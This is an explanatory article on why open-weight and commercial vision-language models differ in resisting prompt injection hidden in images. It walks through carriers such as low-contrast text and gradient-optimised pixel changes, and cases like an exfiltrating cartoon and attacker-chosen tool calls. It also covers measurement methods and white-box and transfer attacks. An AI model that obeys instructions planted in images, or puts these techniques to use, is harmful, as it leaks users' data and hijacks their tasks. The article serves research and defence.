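# Why open and commercial vision-language models differ in resisting instructions hidden in images

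## How an instruction in an image reaches a model, and what counts as open or commercial

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or tool calls. Tool calls are structured requests that make other software act, for instance by sending a message or overwriting a file. People use vision-language models to describe photographs, answer questions about scanned forms and operate a computer from screenshots. Many of those images come from strangers, and some contain writing. This allows image-borne prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows an instruction in a third party's image against the user's wishes.

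Models differ widely in how often they follow instructions hidden in images. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights") and run them. Others are commercial, meaning the vendor keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service. Researchers who try the same attacks on both groups often find that one resists better, but which one and by how much vary with the attack, the attacker's goal and the year.

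A well-known early case dates from October 2023, when GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, was new. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked what it said. GPT-4V replied that it didn't know, and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora was having a 10% off sale. The square contained an instruction to give that answer, written in off-white on a white background. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) recorded the exchange in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. DailyAI reproduced Goodside's post, which presented the square as an unobtrusive background for a web page. Goodside was both attacker and victim in the demonstration, but on a real web page the victim would be a visitor who shows the page to a model without knowing that the background contains writing.

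### From pixels to tokens

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for how Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, processes a square image. Software first scales the image to 896 by 896 pixels, the size the model works on. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 64 patches a side and 4,096 in all. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. Averaging then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors. A linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) brings each vector to the width that the language model uses internally, and the 256 resulting vectors go into the prompt beside the user's words. Engineers call these vectors visual tokens, by analogy with text tokens, the word fragments into which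 a language model splits written input.

The number of visual tokens varies by model. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba, makes H × W / (16 × 16 × 4) visual tokens from an image of H by W pixels, or 784 for the same picture. Kimi-VL, another open model, makes 1,024. Each visual token covers a square about 56 pixels a side in Gemma 3, 32 in Qwen3-VL and 28 in Kimi-VL, which gives a rough idea of how much small text each model must encode in one vector.

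The language model then processes the image and text together. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", where an embedding is the vector that represents a token. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the newer Qwen3.5, where a single network processes visual and text tokens jointly. *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares the vision encoder to a tokenizer, with the projection as the only interface to the space of word embeddings. Qwen3-VL has more than one such interface, because it also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder inside the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

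An attack through an image depends on the language model being able to interpret visual tokens, which developers train it to do. In the first stage of Qwen3-VL's training, Alibaba's team froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the small network between them, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-reading data. This stage is meant to make a picture's vectors usable by a network that learned from text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* illustrates the result with Meta's Llama 4, where the vector for a patch that shows the word "STOP" on a sign should be close to the vector for the typed word. The training aims for this closeness, though NVIDIA gives no measurement of it.

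### Why the model may take image text for a command

In Llama 4, according to NVIDIA, special tokens mark where an image begins and ends. This gives the model a way to distinguish text in the image from text the user typed, but the tokens don't indicate whether the model should follow instructions in the image. No component between the pixels and the answer removes those instructions or reliably gives them lower priority. Whether the model reports an instruction or acts on it depends on its training.

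A blanket rule to ignore instructions in images would break legitimate uses, such as when people photograph a worksheet and expect the model to do the exercises. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) moved users' own instructions from the text prompt into the image, so a model that ignored them would have failed the task. Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated less after this change, while two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, got worse.

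Vendors can still set a default for how much authority images have. The October edition of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, gives images no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. Models have to learn this rule in training, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

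Evidence from plain text suggests that such rules are hard to teach a model. Developers already wrap text in labels that identify its source as the user, the model or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which label a passage carried. The probes classified text that sounded like a user's message as the user's, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The experiments used no images, so it is not known whether words in an image cause the same confusion, but the model processes images and text in one sequence, which gives no obvious reason to expect otherwise.

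Models do not always follow instructions they can read in an image. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions in ordinary language onto document images while a user asked an unrelated question about the document. This succeeded in at most 18% of attempts against three commercial models. They suggest that models may get less training in following instructions from images than from text, and so tend to treat writing in an image as part of the document. This tendency does not reliably protect the models, because their own more elaborate attack succeeded far more often against the same three.

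### Four carriers

The simplest way to put an instruction in an image is to write it as plainly visible text. In one example that Willison collected in 2023, GPT-4 followed an instruction in black text on a white image to stop describing the picture and greet the user. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, placed bright purple text in the middle of ordinary photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, which produced the attacker's output in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the wording. Even visible text can go unnoticed, because an agent may work through hundreds of screenshots that no person ever opens. Visible instructions can also consist of pictures. NVIDIA got models to write a greeting program from a row of pictures showing a printer, a waving person and a globe.

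Small or low-contrast text, as in Goodside's square, is meant to escape human notice while remaining legible to the encoder, but these aims conflict. When Nagaraja and colleagues shrank their purple text, average success fell from 38% at the largest of the reduced sizes to zero at the smallest. Success peaked at 25% when each character took its colour from the patch of photograph behind it, though their best low-visibility configuration reached 64%.

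An attacker can change a model's answer without putting any text in the image, by optimising small changes to its pixels. The attacker computes how a slight change to each pixel would shift the model's output, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a January 2026 post, demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an open-weight model. The test used a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed question asking whether to stop or go. After four rounds, the model's internal score for "stop" was still higher than its score for "go", at 13.1 to 11.8. After twenty rounds, "go" led by 13.7 to 5.6, and the model answered "go". The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", which was not an option in the question.

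Such changes can carry an instruction as well as a single word. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) demonstrated this on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Both followed the injected instruction and still answered questions about the picture correctly, so a user would have had little reason to be suspicious. Computing the changes directly requires the model's weights, so an attacker can do this with an open-weight model but not with a commercial one.

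The fourth carrier, a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values, is often grouped with the third but works differently. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, using eight binary digits for each. Overwriting the last digit changes a value by at most 1, which nobody can see, and an image of 896 by 896 pixels has 896 × 896 × 3 ≈ 2.4 million such digits, enough to store about 50,000 words of English. But the path described above has no step that decodes them. The encoder receives pixel values as brightness, so letters stored in the last digits amount to faint noise, which resizing or lossy compression will largely wipe out. Optimised changes can be just as faint, but the attacker has chosen them for their effect on that particular network.

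Another program, such as a script that an agent runs on the file, would therefore normally have to extract a message hidden in an image's lowest bits. The script's output would then reach the language model as text from a tool, bypassing the vision encoder.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both make a model do something it should not, and writers often confuse them. Willison (2024) devoted a post to the difference. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces his definitions: prompt injection attacks an application through untrusted input that the application joins to its developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. The US standards agency NIST instead classifies jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in a January 2024 note.

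Jailbreaks and injections through images differ in who the attacker is and whether the attack competes with a benign task. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who wants what the developer forbids, while in an injection the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) states the second difference formally, with the user's text defining a task T and the attacker trying to make the model carry out a different task Tₜ instead. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction. In a jailbreak the user already supplies the malicious goal, so the image has no legitimate request to override.

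The distinction matters when comparing models because resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other. Goodside's hidden instruction was to produce an advertisement, which no safety policy forbids. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still have followed it, because the problem was the instruction's source.

Some experiments fall in between. Nagaraja and colleagues assume a third-party attacker, but they sent GPT-4-turbo the image alone, so no user request competed with the injected instruction. Their success rates measure how readily the model follows text in an image, and probably overstate how often it would do so during a user's task.

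### Open-weight, commercial and the three layers

A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. The training data and code may stay secret, so the term covers less than "open source", though companies often use the two interchangeably. "Commercial" here means that the vendor withholds the weights and people can use the model only through the vendor's service, whatever the price. Chen and colleagues group their six models this way, with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as commercial and Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B as open-weight.

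What an experiment measures depends on where it makes contact with the system, and there are three layers at which it can do so.

- **The weights** are the parameters of the encoder, the projection and the language model. A researcher who runs them at home chooses the resizing code and the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and adds no filters unless the experiment calls for them.
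- **The serving pipeline** is whatever the provider runs around the weights when a request comes in: its own resizing, filters on input and output, extra instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* notes that the company may insert system messages of whose existence developers are unaware.
- **The finished product** is the chat application, browser agent or messaging bot, with its tools, its stored files and its way of displaying answers.

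*Multi-Faceted Attack*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, lists alignment tuning, a system prompt and content moderation as the protections that providers layer together. Alignment tuning changes the model's weights. Moderation is usually part of the pipeline, and a system prompt can come from the provider or from whoever built the product.

A second case, from October 2023, shows how much the outermost layer can affect whether an attack succeeds. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, gave GPT-4V a cartoon whose speech bubbles contained instructions to summarise the conversation and put the summary into the web address of an image. The model complied. When the chat application tried to load that image, it sent the private text to Rehberger's server. If the application had refused to load images from unknown servers, the model would still have followed the instructions, but the text would not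 have leaked. Both situations would count as successful attacks in a test of the weights, but only the first would in a test of the product.

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro through its vendor's interface and inside a simulation of OpenClaw, an agent that connects to the chat platform Discord and has prompts warning against instructions in outside data. The model made the attacker's tool call in 85% of cases when asked a question about a document through the interface, and in 100% in the simulation. But in the simulation the attacker could also send a text message with the image, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of the product.

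Outsiders can examine an open-weight model at all three layers. They can't test a commercial model's weights alone, because every request passes through the vendor's pipeline. A typical comparison therefore tests an open model's bare weights against a commercial model's weights plus an unknown amount of protection. If the commercial model scores better, researchers can't tell from the score which layer is responsible.

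Some models do not fit neatly into either group because they are available both as downloadable weights and through a hosted service. Alibaba offers Qwen3-VL both ways, and in February 2026 NVIDIA promoted hosted access to two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Such a model still counts as open-weight when used through a service, because an attacker can download a copy, use it to prepare an image, and send that image to the service. The attack's success depends partly on whether the service resizes the image the same way the attacker's copy did. However, a test run through the service measures the service as well as the model, so it cannot replace a test of the weights.

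A commercial model is still commercial if its vendor lets a customer switch the filters off, because an attacker still has no access to the weights and so cannot compute optimised pixel changes on them directly. Testing with the filters off comes closer to testing the weights alone, but it is hard to tell how close, because outsiders cannot check what else the pipeline does to the image or adds to the prompt.

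## How susceptibility is measured and how the two groups are compared

Researchers express susceptibility as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion of success:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The formula does not define an attempt. Nagaraja and colleagues sent every image to GPT-4-turbo five times and counted each query as an attempt, so 303 successes in 800 queries gave them 38%. Chen and colleagues count a whole campaign as one attempt. A campaign has one document, one attacker's goal and up to 1,600 queries, and it ends early if the attack works. The same model could score 5% when counting queries and 90% when counting campaigns.

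Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate how much repeated queries inflate a success rate. If each query independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K queries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per query becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 queries. They chose 392 because researchers in an earlier jailbreak study had allowed their own method 392 responses per request and the rival method one, then concluded that their own was more effective. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered "harmful" requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to injections.

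The susceptibility gap compares the two groups of models:

susceptibility gap = mean rate of the open-weight models − mean rate of the commercial models

It is positive when the open-weight models follow injected instructions more often. Each model counts once, however many attempts it received.

The modality difference compares two ways of giving one model the same instruction:

modality difference = rate with the instruction as an image − rate with it as text

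*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) compares how often models comply with 1,000 jailbreak prompts presented as text and as images. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of them as text and 7.7% as images at the most effective font size, a difference (image minus text) of −27.9 percentage points. For the open-weight Qwen3-VL-4B, the difference was −0.7 points.

A negative value may mean that the model misread the image, or that it read the words but gave them less weight than typed ones. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) faced the same ambiguity when it tested whether models misreport a scene when given an incentive to. Three open-weight models complied less often when they saw the scene than when they read a description of it, by 14 points on average. The paper could rule out misperception as the cause for only one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

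### Reading, obeying and carrying out

An injection succeeds only if the model reads the instruction, obeys it and carries it out correctly. The success rate is therefore a product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(reads) × P(obeys, having read) × P(carries out correctly, having obeyed)

Suppose two models correctly carry out every injection they obey. Model A reads 95% of the injections and obeys 20% of those, so its rate is 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. Model B reads 40% and obeys 47.5% of those, so its rate is also 19% (0.40 × 0.475). If the attacker enlarges the text until B also reads 95% of the injections, B's rate rises to 45%, while A's stays at 19%. The original test would have ranked the two models as equal, although B's low score came mostly from failing to read the text.

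Separating the factors takes extra measurements, and the simplest one for reading is a control question. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, wrote instructions on a photograph of a tiger and separately asked each model what text the image contained. Every model could repeat the text, from the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma to GPT-4o. But PaliGemma, Qwen-VL 7B, MiniGPT and the LLaVA models of up to 32 billion parameters did not obey even an instruction to say hello. LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 did. The test was small and used large, clear lettering. Asking directly about text also makes a model more likely to notice writing that it might miss during another task, so the control question probably gives an upper limit on P(reads).

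In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) isolated the last factor by multiplying the share of answers that switched to the attacker's task by the share of those switched answers that were correct. For GPT-4V, this gave 17.0% × 92.9% = 15.8%.

Agents that click and type through many steps can obey a hidden instruction far more often than they complete it. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) therefore report two rates for *VPI-Bench*, a set of 306 test cases on imitation websites. The attempted rate is the share of cases in which the agent starts the malicious task, and the success rate is the share in which it finishes. Dividing the success rate by the attempted rate estimates the probability that an agent carries out the task correctly once it has obeyed.

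*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures susceptibility at three levels. "Diversion" means the agent lands on the attacker's page, "engagement" means it interacts with the page, and "compromise" means it completes the attacker's objective, for instance by typing into a fake sign-in form. The researchers determine all three from page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, so no one has to interpret what the agent wrote.

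The gap between levels can be large. In *ANGLER* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, agents engaged with injected pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker's objective was complete at the end in only 17.1%. Counting clicks instead of finished attacks would roughly triple the reported rate.

An attack that fails only at execution is poor evidence that a model is safe. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) passed known web attacks through three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build). The few differences between them came from execution failures, such as malformed or abandoned calls. Similar failures disrupted legitimate work, and the agents completed only 76% to 83% of benign task attempts. A model that often makes faulty tool calls will also fail to carry out some attacks, which lowers its attack success rate without making it better at resisting them. Researchers therefore need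 to report each model's benign task completion rate alongside its attack success rate.

### How certain a rate is, and how certain a gap

In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tool-call test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made the attacker's call in 47 of 100 cases. The standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100), or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 37% to 57%. The two models' true rates could therefore differ by several points even though their scores are identical. A model that scored zero in 100 attempts could still have a true rate of around 3%.

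These intervals assume that the attempts are independent, but repeated queries about the same image are correlated. If each image gets m queries whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For twenty images queried five times each, with ρ at 0.8, this factor is 4.2, which widens the margin around 47% from about 10 points to about 20. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors that allow for repeated sampling can be more than three times the naive ones. It adds that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

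Testing every model on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Some images are easy to attack for any model, and subtracting one model's result from another's on each image removes that shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these paired differences for comparing two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which pairing made a test several times more powerful.

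Comparing groups is harder, because the strength of a claim about open and commercial models in general depends mainly on how many models are tested, and making more attempts per model adds little. A permutation test reassigns the labels "open" and "commercial" in every possible way and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Three models per group allow 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 assignments. If all three open-weight models score worse than all three commercial ones, only the true assignment gives so large a gap, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible with three models per group, however many attempts are made on each model. Chen and colleagues' adaptive tool-call test almost completely separates the two groups, but one open-weight and one commercial model tie at 85%, so its p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

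*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of injections aimed at wearable devices, tests six open-weight and six commercial models. Twelve models can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. However, four of the open-weight models are versions of Qwen and two are versions of Llama, while the commercial models come from three vendors. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so the six in each group are not independent. If each developer counts once, the comparison is two against three, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 1/10.

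None of this is necessary for a claim about particular models. For example, someone choosing between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-27B can rely on those two models' rates and intervals.

### Choices that move the result

Tests differ in whether the injected instruction competes with a user request. Chen and colleagues always included a competing request, while Nagaraja and colleagues included none. Balakrishnan and colleagues typed a request to follow the instructions in the image, so a model that obeyed was doing what the user asked. The choice of request also matters, because Cao and colleagues found that agents were more likely to adopt an injected instruction when it resembled the user's task. If a vendor has trained its model to put the user's request first, a test without a request can't detect the benefit.

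Measured susceptibility depends on what counts as a successful attack. In an extreme case, *VisInject* (2026), optimised pixel changes affected the output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 100% of trials but delivered the attacker's chosen content in only 0.41%. A table could report either figure as "attack success". Chen and colleagues used a strict criterion for tool calls, counting only a call in the model's native format with the exact function name and arguments. A model that wrote the call as Python code was therefore counted as having resisted. Exact matching is easy to reproduce, but it counts failed attempts to comply as resistance, which may favour the smaller models in a comparison.

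**The judge.** Where success can't be matched exactly, researchers usually have another language model decide, and its errors can create a gap by themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their worked example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet one system scores 60% and the other 46%. The formula shows how: for the first system the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, while for the second the figures are 76% and 16%. If one system were open-weight and the other commercial, readers would see a 14-point gap where none exists.

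Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They also cite evidence that models used as judges favour their own output. This could have biased the results of Balakrishnan and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to judge both itself and its competitors.

How often judges agree with people varies by study and by what is being judged. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 96 of 100 agent runs, and all four errors were false positives. Kimura and colleagues found 88% agreement on which task a model had answered but only 69% on whether the answer was correct. Cao and colleagues take a majority vote of three judges, which should remove some errors specific to one judge but can't remove errors the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that agreement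 among judges did not reliably mean they were right.

A better remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's answers and to estimate TPR and FPR separately for each model. The true rate is then α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

A fixed attack uses the same wording for every model, while an adaptive attack revises it after each answer. Of all the measurement choices, the choice between them has the best evidence that it can change how the two groups compare. With the same six models and the same tool calls, the gap in Chen and colleagues' results was about −1 point for a fixed attack and +34 points for their adaptive one. When Zhang and colleagues gave attackers knowledge of each defence and up to ten rounds of feedback, the average compromise rate across the defended agents reached about 92%.

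Results for adaptive attacks have to include the query budget. If queries are independent, a wording that works once in 500 queries on average would succeed at least once in 1,600 queries 96% of the time. Resending the final image several times would show whether the injection works reliably or succeeded by luck.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested commercial models with the guardrail filters switched off, which makes the scores easier to compare with those of an open-weight model run without filters. Most customers will use the commercial models with filters on, so it is useful to measure them both ways.

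Chen and colleagues put the image in the user's turn, as if the user had uploaded it. An agent that takes its own screenshots may receive them as tool output instead. They did not test this setup, but they expect their attack to be weaker there because developers train models to give tool output less authority than the user's messages.

*ANGLER* shows that a model's measured susceptibility can depend heavily on the injection channel. Across four types of attack, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with content injected into web pages in at most 5.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. But direct prompt injection succeeded against them 32.5% and 32.9% of the time, respectively. Testing only one channel would give the wrong impression of both models.

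In Zhu's test, results differed between small and large models, and the open-weight LLaVA-72B fell in the same group as GPT-4. A comparison of small open-weight models with large commercial ones could easily mistake this effect of size for an effect of openness. The only model that Balakrishnan and colleagues label open has 4 billion parameters, and they count Mistral-Large-3 as proprietary although its weights are public. Differences in age raise a similar problem, because developers learn about attacks and train later models against them.

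Commercial models can also change while their names stay the same. Kimura and colleagues reported using gpt-4-vision-preview and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, but the model list in *Devil in the Lens* includes "claude-haiku" and "claude-sonnet", names that several generations of models have shared. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat a test on it years later, but a vendor may withdraw a commercial model.

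The table below shows how four studies of both open and commercial models differ on some of these points. The last column gives the smallest one-sided p-value each study could reach with the groups as labelled.

| Study | Commercial / open-weight | Does the user have a competing task? | Who or what decides success | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura and colleagues | 2 / 3 | Yes | GPT-4 and GPT-4V | 1/10 |
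| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 3 / 1 | No, the user asks the model to follow the image | GPT-4o | 1/4 |
| *Devil in the Lens* | 6 / 6 | Yes | GPT-5.2 | 1/924 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 / 3 | Yes | Exact match for tool calls | 1/20 |

Averaging the gaps from these studies would make little sense, since they measure different things.

### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison could use five models per group, each from a different developer. Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value in a permutation test would be about 0.004. Researchers would pair the models across groups by release date and ability on benign tasks rather than by size, which vendors rarely publish for commercial models. They would record the exact version of each model and the date of every query, and run the whole test within a few weeks.

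Every model would receive the same documents, user questions and attacker's goals, in four conditions:

1. The clean image with the user's question, which measures how well the model does the benign task.
2. The injected image with the same question, which gives the attack success rate.
3. The clean image and the question, with the injected instruction supplied as text from an outside source, which gives the modality difference.
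4. The injected image with a request to transcribe its text, which estimates how often the model can read the instruction.

For models that accept images in both the user's turn and tool output, the second condition would run twice, once with the image in each place. The text in the third condition would appear in the same place as the image it is compared with, so that the measured difference between image and text doesn't also include the effect of moving the instruction from one role to another.

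The main comparison could use only attacks that rely on a model's answers, since attacks that need the weights can't be run on the commercial models. Each model would face a fixed set of injections, then an adaptive attacker allowed the same number of queries for every model. Attacks computed from the open-weight models' parameters would go in a separate column, because they measure how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Those results would not show how a commercial model would respond to an attacker with the same access.

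The first run would have filters off wherever the vendor allows it. The second would use the commercial models as customers normally get them and add a published filter to the open-weight models. An attack would count as successful if it produced an exact tool call or an entry in a server log. Any attack goal that needed a judge would also need a sample of human labels for each model.

The analysis would report each model's susceptibility rate with an uncertainty interval that accounts for repeated use of the same images. It would test the difference between open and commercial models by shuffling those labels among the models, keeping each model's results together.

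Cost is probably the main reason nobody has done all this. With Chen and colleagues' limit of 1,600 queries per task, testing ten models on 100 tasks could take 1.6 million queries for a single attacker's goal, not counting queries to the attacking and judging models. A smaller limit would be acceptable if it were the same for every model, but it might miss weaknesses in the most resistant ones. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds of 32 candidates to succeed, while attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B took one. Stopping after ten rounds would have made Claude look considerably safer and changed the other two models' scores much less.

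## Attacks that need the model's weights and attacks that do not

An attacker who has downloaded a model can use its parameters to work out which pixel changes will produce a chosen answer, which researchers call a white-box attack. A black-box attack uses only the model's answers, and a transfer attack uses an image prepared on one model against another. An attacker can try all three on an open-weight model but only black-box and transfer attacks on a commercial one. How much this protects commercial models depends on whether images prepared on other models also work on them, and on what an attacker can achieve using only their answers.

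### Optimising an image against known weights

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the log-probability is a sum:

log P(y | image, question) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The attacker chooses y and looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes y as probable as possible, whatever the user asks. This means choosing δ to minimise

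loss(δ) = − Σ_q log P(y | x + δ, q), where no pixel value changes by more than ε

The sum runs over a collection of sample questions q. The limit ε controls how visible the change is, and 16 on the scale from 0 to 255 is a common choice. The attacker then repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the model on the altered image with a sample question, supplying the target's earlier tokens at each position. The loss then measures how probable the next correct token is, even where the model would have started its answer differently.
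2. Work backwards from the loss through the language model, the projection and the vision encoder, to find how a tiny change in each pixel value would raise or lower it.
3. Move every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any change larger than ε.

At the end, the attacker rounds the pixel values to whole numbers so that an ordinary image file can store them.

The second step needs the weights, but a commercial service usually returns only text. An attacker could try to estimate the same slopes by altering one pixel value at a time, but an image of 896 by 896 pixels has 2.4 million values, so a single update to the image would take 2.4 million queries. Other methods need fewer queries, but they still require some measure of how close the model came to the target answer, which the text alone often doesn't provide.

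In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used this procedure to make four kinds of image for attacking a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The first kind made the model answer every question with a fixed sentence containing a link. The second made it wrap the user's text in a command that would email that text to the attacker. The third, a jailbreak, made it comply with harmful requests, and the fourth made it claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. All four succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the best fixed-sentence images reached 100%.

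They counted an attack as successful only if the model output the fixed sentence exactly, or wrote a valid email command containing the user's text. For these two goals, they optimised the images on questions from a set of 52,000 and tested them on 1,000 others, so the attacker did not need to know what the user would ask. They also trained small square patches for an attacker who controls one picture on a web page that an agent sees in a screenshot. Making a fixed-sentence image took up to twelve hours on one data-centre GPU, and they found no working image under the tightest limit on pixel changes.

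The Eiffel Tower attack is the closest of the four to an instruction hidden in pixels, because the image has the effect of a typed prompt. To build the image, Bailey and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the model gave to each token when it had the typed prompt, then optimised the image until the model gave similar probabilities without the prompt. They also tried informally to bring the image's visual tokens close to the vectors for the typed words, but this failed because vectors from images and vectors from text lie too far apart. Using probabilities helped because most questions have nothing to do with Paris. A false claim about the Eiffel Tower does not change the model's answer about the capital of the United States, but it may slightly change the probabilities behind that answer, and the optimiser can use those changes to adjust the image.

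LLaVA is an old model, but white-box attacks still work on somewhat newer ones. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) presents a method called CrossMPI and reports a 99% white-box success rate on four open models, the newest being Qwen2-VL. The goal was easier, since the model only had to name an animal or object the attacker chose.

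### Disturbed answers and delivered messages

*VisInject* argues that many of the high success rates reported in this field do not distinguish between a change in the model's answer and the appearance of the attacker's content in that answer. To measure the two separately, the researchers optimised images for seven target phrases on groups of two to four small open models. They converted the results into faint noise, added the noise to seven photographs and screenshots, and asked the models fifteen harmless questions about each. Of the 6,615 answers, 66.4% differed clearly in wording from the answers to the clean image. Only 0.756% contained anything related to the target phrase, and only two (0.030%) contained the phrase itself. In both, Qwen2.5-VL-3B included the attacker's web address in its description of a screenshot of computer code.

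The criticism is fair where a test counts any changed answer as a success. It doesn't apply to the fixed-sentence results in *Image Hijacks*, where the output had to match the target exactly. The low rate in *VisInject* does not show that direct white-box attacks fail, because *VisInject* passed the optimised image through a second network instead of adding it directly to the photograph. That network generates noise for ordinary photographs and was not trained to preserve a particular phrase. The paper gives this step as one cause of the loss. In one case the attacker's "card number" came out as "account number".

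The 66.4% also combines very different results. One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave unchanged answers in all 2,205 of its trials, a third of the total, while the other three changed theirs in more than 99% of cases. This difference explains why disturbance rises from 50.0% to 66.2% to 74.7% as the attacker optimises on two, three and four models. The researchers tested each image on the same models they had optimised it on, which always included BLIP-2. If BLIP-2 never changes its answer and the others nearly always do, the rates should be close to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which they are. The paper instead takes the rise as a sign that optimising on more models makes the attack broader.

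*VisInject* suggests that BLIP-2 may resist attacks because it compresses each image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, and that other developers could copy this as a defence. *CrossMPI* makes this explanation doubtful, because under the same limit on pixel changes its attack images succeeded against BLIP-2 in 81% to 96% of cases, even though the attacker had prepared them on other models. The two papers may have used different versions of BLIP-2, but it seems more likely that the noise-generating network or the resizing in *VisInject* removed whatever would have affected the model.

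### Do optimised images transfer?

If an image optimised on an open model also worked on a commercial one, withholding the commercial model's weights would give little protection. Researchers call the model used to optimise the image a surrogate.

CrossMPI is designed to transfer from a surrogate to other models. It optimises the image so that activity in the surrogate's middle layers, where information from the picture and the question combines, resembles the activity that the attacker's own question and picture would produce. The paper reports an average success rate of 66% on models other than the surrogate and describes this as a black-box result. The attacker had no access to the targets' weights, but all six targets are open-weight models, so the result is not direct evidence about commercial ones. Five of the six are closely related designs from 2023, and the attack averages 75% on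 them. It averages 21% on the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, with rates from 13% to 29% depending on the set of images. The surrogate for Qwen2.5-VL was Qwen2-VL, its immediate predecessor from the same developer, so even a close relative was a poor substitute. These figures also use the best surrogate for each target, which a real attacker would have to guess.

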